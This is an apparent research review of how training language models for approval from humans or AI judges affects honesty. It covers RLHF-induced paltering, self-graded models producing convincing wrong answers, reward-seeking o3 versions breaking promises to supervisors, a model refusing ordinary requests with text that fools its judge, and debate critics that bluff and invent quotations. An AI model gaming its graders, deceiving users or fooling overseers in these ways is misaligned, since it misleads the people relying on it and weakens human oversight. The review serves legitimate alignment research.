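Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They said real judges have too little time to check a long article, and a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates this limitation. They stand by the word "unintended" because they neither prompted the model to deceive people nor rewarded deception as such, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to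 train on full-length texts.

The critics objected that earlier experiments had given judges who lacked the story other help, including a tool that verified quotations. They also complained that the paper never disclosed that the reward model lacked the story. A table in the paper's appendix does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs to the model in training, which did receive part of the story. Readers could hardly have worked out the design from that table.

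The critics are right that this was not a standard training set-up for the reading task. The human results are still evidence of what can happen when a reward can't depend on the truth. The model learned to write arguments for a reward model that didn't have the story, and those arguments also misled people who had three minutes to consult the story.

The critics did not repeat the human study after the corrected run. The retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows whether those answers had become more convincing. The critics also did not retrain a model on the programming task or with the task-specific reward model.

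### Sales assistants and the Bullshit Index

People often have to judge an answer without seeing the facts behind it. In *Machine Bullshit*'s main experiment, a shopper chose among three products knowing only their prices, while an AI assistant had a table of their features with some entries missing. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. They varied what the assistant knew about one feature of the cheapest product, and an AI judge recorded what the assistant told the shopper about it.

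| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so when the assistant said that a product had the feature, its table supported the claim 73% of the time before RLHF (87.5 ÷ 120.2) but only 39% afterwards (97.8 ÷ 250.2). Based on their estimates of the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues found that it had become less likely to report the facts, rather than confused about them.

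The Bullshit Index, 1 − |r|, is meant to capture this. In full, the correlation r between beliefs and assertions is:

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(q(1 − q)) ÷ s

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, m₀ is its average belief in those it denies, q is the share of statements it asserts, and s is the standard deviation of its beliefs. The index rose from 0.38 to about 0.66 after RLHF.

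The index can be high even if the model's assertions depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it asserts everything it considers at least 50% likely, r is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it asserts everything it considers at least 5% likely, r is 0.38 and the index is 0.62. The second model is reckless, but it isn't indifferent to its beliefs, since it never asserts anything it thinks almost certainly false. The increase after RLHF could therefore reflect a lower standard for asserting things. A lower standard would mislead shoppers just as badly as indifference, but it might need a different remedy.

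Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four kinds of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest". Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its risks. Unverified claims are confident statements without support. The table gives the increases they reported after RLHF in the shopping task, in BullshitEval (conversations with 100 kinds of AI assistant) and on political questions. The last column gives the estimated effect of each kind on the value shoppers got from their choice.

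| Kind | Shopping | BullshitEval | Politics | Effect on shoppers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% | +0.11 → +0.08 |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% | −0.15 → +0.04 |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

Paltering became both more common and more harmful. The increases were much smaller outside the shopping task, so the large figures probably depend on a setting where the user can check little and a pleasing answer is easy to guess. All these counts also rely on an AI judge to apply categories that people can hardly agree on. The figures for false claims about product features are more reliable because the assistant's own table shows what information it had.

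This experiment based the reward on how satisfied shoppers were before they had used the product. Rewards based on ratings collected a month later would track the truth more closely.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

Some developers avoid paying for human ratings by having a model grade its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on grade-school maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question, judged them without seeing the correct solution, and then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low.

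After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%. Only 20% of them were correct, down from 21% at the start. Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The table's figures for correct answers are calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
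| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers, but none accepted noticeably more right ones. This is close to a purely sophistical effect, although the model used no recognisable rhetoric. Its persuasive wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

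*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes two ways a model that grades itself can raise its reward. It can write answers that meet its existing grading standards, or it can grade more leniently, in the extreme case approving nearly everything. Zhou separated these effects by having the original, untrained model judge the later answers. The original model also accepted far more of the wrong ones (89%, up from 65%), so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded correct final answers, the judge's acceptance rate did not outpace accuracy.

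How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If A is the model's accuracy, W the share of wrong answers accepted and R the share of right answers accepted, then:

approval − accuracy = (1 − A) × W − A × (1 − R)

The gap cannot exceed 1 − A. At 20% accuracy, it could reach 80 points, and in Zhou's main experiment it was about 74. When the model could reason at length and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 points. The re-examined reading experiment fits this pattern, since the retrained model was right most of the time by then and had fewer errors left to disguise. But a small gap does not prove that the remaining errors are harmless. After training, the judge still accepted 54% of the reasoning model's wrong answers.

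Several obvious remedies failed. When three models from different companies had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and a model trained against all three at once learned to satisfy them all. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. But when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was still in view. Using a similar check as the training reward kept wrong answers from gaining approval at all.

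This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare. It made matters worse with a small code judge whose own solutions were usually wrong, and it has no obvious equivalent for an essay on four-day weeks. Zhou's training results also vary. When a Gemma model replaced Qwen, approval outpaced accuracy in three of five runs.

Judging answers by agreement instead of plausibility has a similar weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a training run that rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising.

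Training against one bias can also produce the opposite one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts to make it less sycophantic. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. An opposing critic is another possible remedy, and it reduced judge hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

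### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests such as short essays, which have no single correct answer. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges and had the large model grade the results.

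Models trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned close to the maximum from those judges, but the large model's scores for them fell. A bigger judge only delayed this. When the judges had learned to reason as the large model did, the large model's scores rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the higher scores were misleading. In the case they examined most closely, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. Changing the large model's instructions did not stop it from approving these replies.

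The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing section of a popular benchmark. This is evidence only about AI judges, since a person who had asked for an essay would hardly be satisfied with a refusal.

The result also shows that a judge's performance on a fixed test reveals little about its value in training. On existing answers, the best reasoning judge matched the large model's scores only slightly better than a larger judge that did not reason (0.89 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A fixed test contains few answers optimised to fool the judge.

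### Training for persuasion

Some people may want a model to change users' minds, which is different from winning their approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this directly with 76,977 British adults, who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and an AI fact-checker rated the model's claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

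In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects replies without altering the chatbot, so it is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning. With two Llama models, it increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points without making them significantly more persuasive.

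The evidence suggests that falsehoods don't make a model more persuasive. When told to use fabricated information, the larger Llama model made less accurate claims and was no more persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the number of these claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. Selecting for persuasion raised that number and, as a side effect, made the claims less accurate.

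When told to rely on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Few people could check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat, so this kind of persuasion somewhat resembles an argument too long to check. But the positions it argued for were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps false conclusions more than true ones.

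### Three separate effects

These experiments measured different things. Training can make judges accept more wrong answers, make the content less accurate, or make a named tactic more common, and each can happen without the others. Zhou's model became more convincing with no change in accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues can become more common without making a model more persuasive.

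| Study | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of the content | Named tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Up 18 to 24 points (people) | Little change | Described but not counted |
| Liang and colleagues | Not measured | Down sharply | Up in all four categories |
| Zhou | Up 9 to 26 points (AI judges) | No change | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Higher scores for useless replies (AI judges) | Not measured | One trick described |
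| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not measured | Down 2.2 points | Not counted after training |

Only the evidence in the first column directly tests the argument's conclusion, and the only human evidence there comes from the disputed experiment. The last column gives the weakest support for a claim about sophistry in general, because none of these studies counted motte-and-bailey arguments, burden shifting or definitional regress. Training can also make named tactics rarer, as it did when Mouchel and colleagues used preference data labelled with fallacies.

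### Whether the model aims at the grader

A model could become more convincing because training reinforced whatever had worked, without the model representing the judge. Alternatively, its behaviour could depend on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the degree of this dependence reward-seeking and introduces a test for it.

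The test works as follows:

1. The researchers write thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

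Changing both the grader's and the developers' preferences at once matters because, if the documents described only the grader's wishes, a model might assume that its developers wanted the same thing and follow the grader for the developers' sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

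| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it predicted otherwise. It could therefore score well on an ordinary honesty test if it predicted that the grader valued honesty. The model's coding style, such as which quotation marks it used, also matched the grader's preferences more closely as training went on.

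The documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not notice, and the model versions they tested lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The tasks involved writing code and keeping promises rather than persuading anyone, and the grader in the documents was an automated program, not a person giving approval. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. The argument that training for approval rewards sophistry doesn't depend on this sensitivity, but it would help a model adapt its sophistry to the grader.

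The same method could test arguments directly. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward holding a position under challenge, while users want it to admit mistakes. A second copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy answered challenges with motte-and-bailey arguments much more often than the second, the model's choice of tactic would depend on what it had learned about graders.

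## Whether an opponent's objections protect the judge

A model trained for approval can be rewarded for convincing errors if nobody points them out to the judge. In debate, an opposing model tries to point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei based debate on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If they are right, a model that argues for a wrong answer should usually lose to an equally capable opponent, and training should favour right answers.

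Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw, which may be impossible in an obfuscated argument, and the judge can tell a sound objection from a spurious one. Both models also have to try to win, because two models working together could easily fool the judge. Li and colleagues prove that, in their protocol, a debater with a true claim and a stable argument can win honestly whatever the opponent does. But the protocol takes human judgments as given, so it offers no protection where people are consistently wrong.

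Suppose half of all answers are right, and a judge who hears no objections accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 56% chance of being right. If an opponent talks the judge out of half of the wrong answers it would have accepted, but only a tenth of the right ones, the chance rises to 70%. If the opponent talks the judge out of half of each, the chance stays at 56%. Objections that work equally well against right and wrong answers are themselves a sophistical tactic, and they make the judge accept fewer answers without making its approval more informative.

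### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The early experiments with models mostly used stories from QuALITY that the debaters could read but the judge could not. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

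*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with models. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them further. People judged more accurately than models under every protocol.

When the story is hidden from the judge, an opponent can help by quoting passages that the first debater left out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, also 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge could see everything. Debate still beat consultancy. But where nothing was hidden, debate was little better than having the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

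Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. In many of these experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant a side, often the wrong one. A judge who trusted such a consultant would do badly for reasons that have little to do with how models normally answer questions.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both debating models choose their own positions. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic. The researchers also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

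| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
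| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. These two differences occurred together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

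Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Debate depends on critics having this effect. Explanations had the opposite effect on the multimodal judges.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite, adds a maths task and redescribes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. This can't mean the ability to solve the task unaided, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. The tasks differ in difficulty, so there could still be a threshold in general ability, but five pairings are too few to locate it.

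Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later rounds. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique can replace a full debate and uses fewer resources. However, their critic had not been trained to win and could agree with a solution it assessed as correct. The experiment therefore tests whether a good second opinion helps a judge, which is an easier situation than facing an opponent who will object to anything.

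### The same debates before people and models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, using judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about these subjects. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing. In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. One debate was about whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or had never sustained a fusion reaction. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Every judge chose between the two statements before and after the debate. The table shows the results for people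 and for models whose prompts did not tell them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

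The human result is encouraging but weaker than it first appears. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. After reading a debate, people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time.

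Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. The researchers also ran versions in which the prompt gave each model a true or false general belief about the topic. With those prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but had no significant effect on GPT-5.2, the only model it had significantly helped before. The prompts contained instructions both to keep to a viewpoint and to change it if the arguments were good enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

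### Juries

Adding more judges helps if their mistakes are random. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time, and seven do so 71% of the time. If all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time however many there are.

Mistakes that judges share matter more in debate than in an ordinary poll, because a debater can steer the argument towards a claim that judges tend to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point for debate. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris's team proposes diverse juries as a possible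 remedy, but predicts that larger juries won't help if the members share a bias.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. After a debate, individuals were right 61.3% of the time. Majority votes among groups of these people were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident members' votes counted for more. Most of the improvement over people's initial answers therefore came from the debate, and little came from the voting. Letting people discuss the case afterwards added nothing.

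Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference, but the mix of judges did. After the debate, the judges discussed the case and could change their answers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised panel accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports using diverse juries, although the prompts for the mixed panels also included different demographic personas, which may explain some of the effect.

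Other evidence suggests that diversity is hard to get from models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between errors within AI juries, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of copies of a Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, the same statistical model implies that three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 60.3% of the time, compared with 65% if their errors were independent. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

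*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median verdict of several judges. None was significantly better than the best single judge. On 83 questions that Jev, a specialised grading model, had confidently got wrong, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times.

*RoPoLL* (2026) presents a method for combining scores that tolerates corruption of up to half the jury, whereas a single corrupted judge can distort a simple average without limit. This helps if a debater fools a few judges, but no method of combining verdicts can recover the right answer when nearly all the judges make the same mistake.

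### Training with a critic

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported an experiment that used debate to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge itself never changed during training. Each round of debate went as follows:

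1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge and no critic, and another with the correct answers as the reward.

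| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed 2.1 points (45%) of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

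They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 70 of those and five wrong answers scores 0.73. A judge who accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones scores only 0.34, although 79% of its verdicts are correct. The judge's MCC declined steadily during training without a critic, but held up for much longer with one.

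The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop this trick, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept checking the solutions step by step.

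### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The DeepMind team reports that accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that a judge that rejects nearly every answer rewards right answers hardly more than wrong ones, so the solver has little to learn from.

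The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and all three kept training stable. They tested no limit longer than 150 words, so the threshold for stability is unknown. Even at 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. A tighter limit would make it harder to explain real flaws that need more than a few sentences.

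Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Given one prompt to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got no reward for agreeing.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. But the solver also learned to argue badly in its replies, using capital letters and accusing the critic.

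The DeepMind team accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of guilt, and point out that only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. This is reasonable if the aim is a better solver. But the solver and the critic are the same model, so the finished model has also learned to bluff when asked to criticise. The experiment measured its accuracy in maths, so it doesn't show whether the model would also bluff in other kinds of work.

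A further test raises doubts about the claim that lies are easy to refute. The researchers trained a critic with two different rewards, both based on the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic can learn to recognise errors and still struggle to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changes its verdict or because its verdicts are noisy.

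### Why other experiments differ

Another 2026 experiment, which the DeepMind researchers discuss, trained Qwen3-30B on competition maths with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When each side had two turns, the critic would agree with the solution in its first turn and call it wrong in its second, when the solver could no longer reply.

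The DeepMind team's explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems, so the other researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most answers are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win only by inventing some. The other researchers' critic also spoke last and could write far more than 150 words. The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. DeepMind's critic also dominated when it could write at length, and in both experiments answers improved even though the critic's objections were often bad.

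Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in 2026. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew several solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. For a pool of N solutions, the chance that the solver keeps the one ranked r from the bottom after n draws is:

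P(r) = (r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50, for example, the method keeps the judge's favourite about 18% of the time. It can also select the most damaging critiques, so the researchers could strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain on average. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

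This seems to conflict with the DeepMind results, where early trials with a fixed critic did about as badly as trials with no critic, or worse. A difference in method could explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning can produce a new trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, while selecting from 50 solutions to one question can't. A fixed critic may be unable to counter such a trick. Arcadia Alignment also say that their sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

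### Which objections won

None of these studies appears to have counted which argumentative tactics won debates, but their transcripts give some indications. In the main DeepMind experiment, the critic often convinced the judge when it pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. The critic also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the verdicts. When both readings give the same answer, such a complaint resembles an unfair demand for a definition.

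Elasky and colleagues studied the judges' errors instead. In the visual puzzles, judges mostly went wrong by adopting the solver's view of the problem, much as human judges did in the ice-cube debates. Their errors in programming came mostly from taking shortcuts.

Specific counterexamples persuaded the judge in the Arcadia Alignment study, even when the critic had miscalculated them. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and moves to a neighbouring point at random. The task was to find the average number of moves needed to visit both ends. The solver's formula gave 6. When one critic also got 6 and found no counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When another critic got 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

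The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The first move always takes the walker to an end. Let E be the average number of further moves needed to reach the other end. The next two moves take the walker to the middle and then to an end, which is the same end half the time, so E = 2 + E/2 and E = 4. Adding the first move gives 5. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge reached the correct verdict without noticing that the critic's own figure was wrong too.

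To test whether miscalculated counterexamples are a sophistical tactic, researchers could label the objections in existing transcripts by type and compare rejection rates for right and wrong answers. The DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment experiments already have the true answers this requires.
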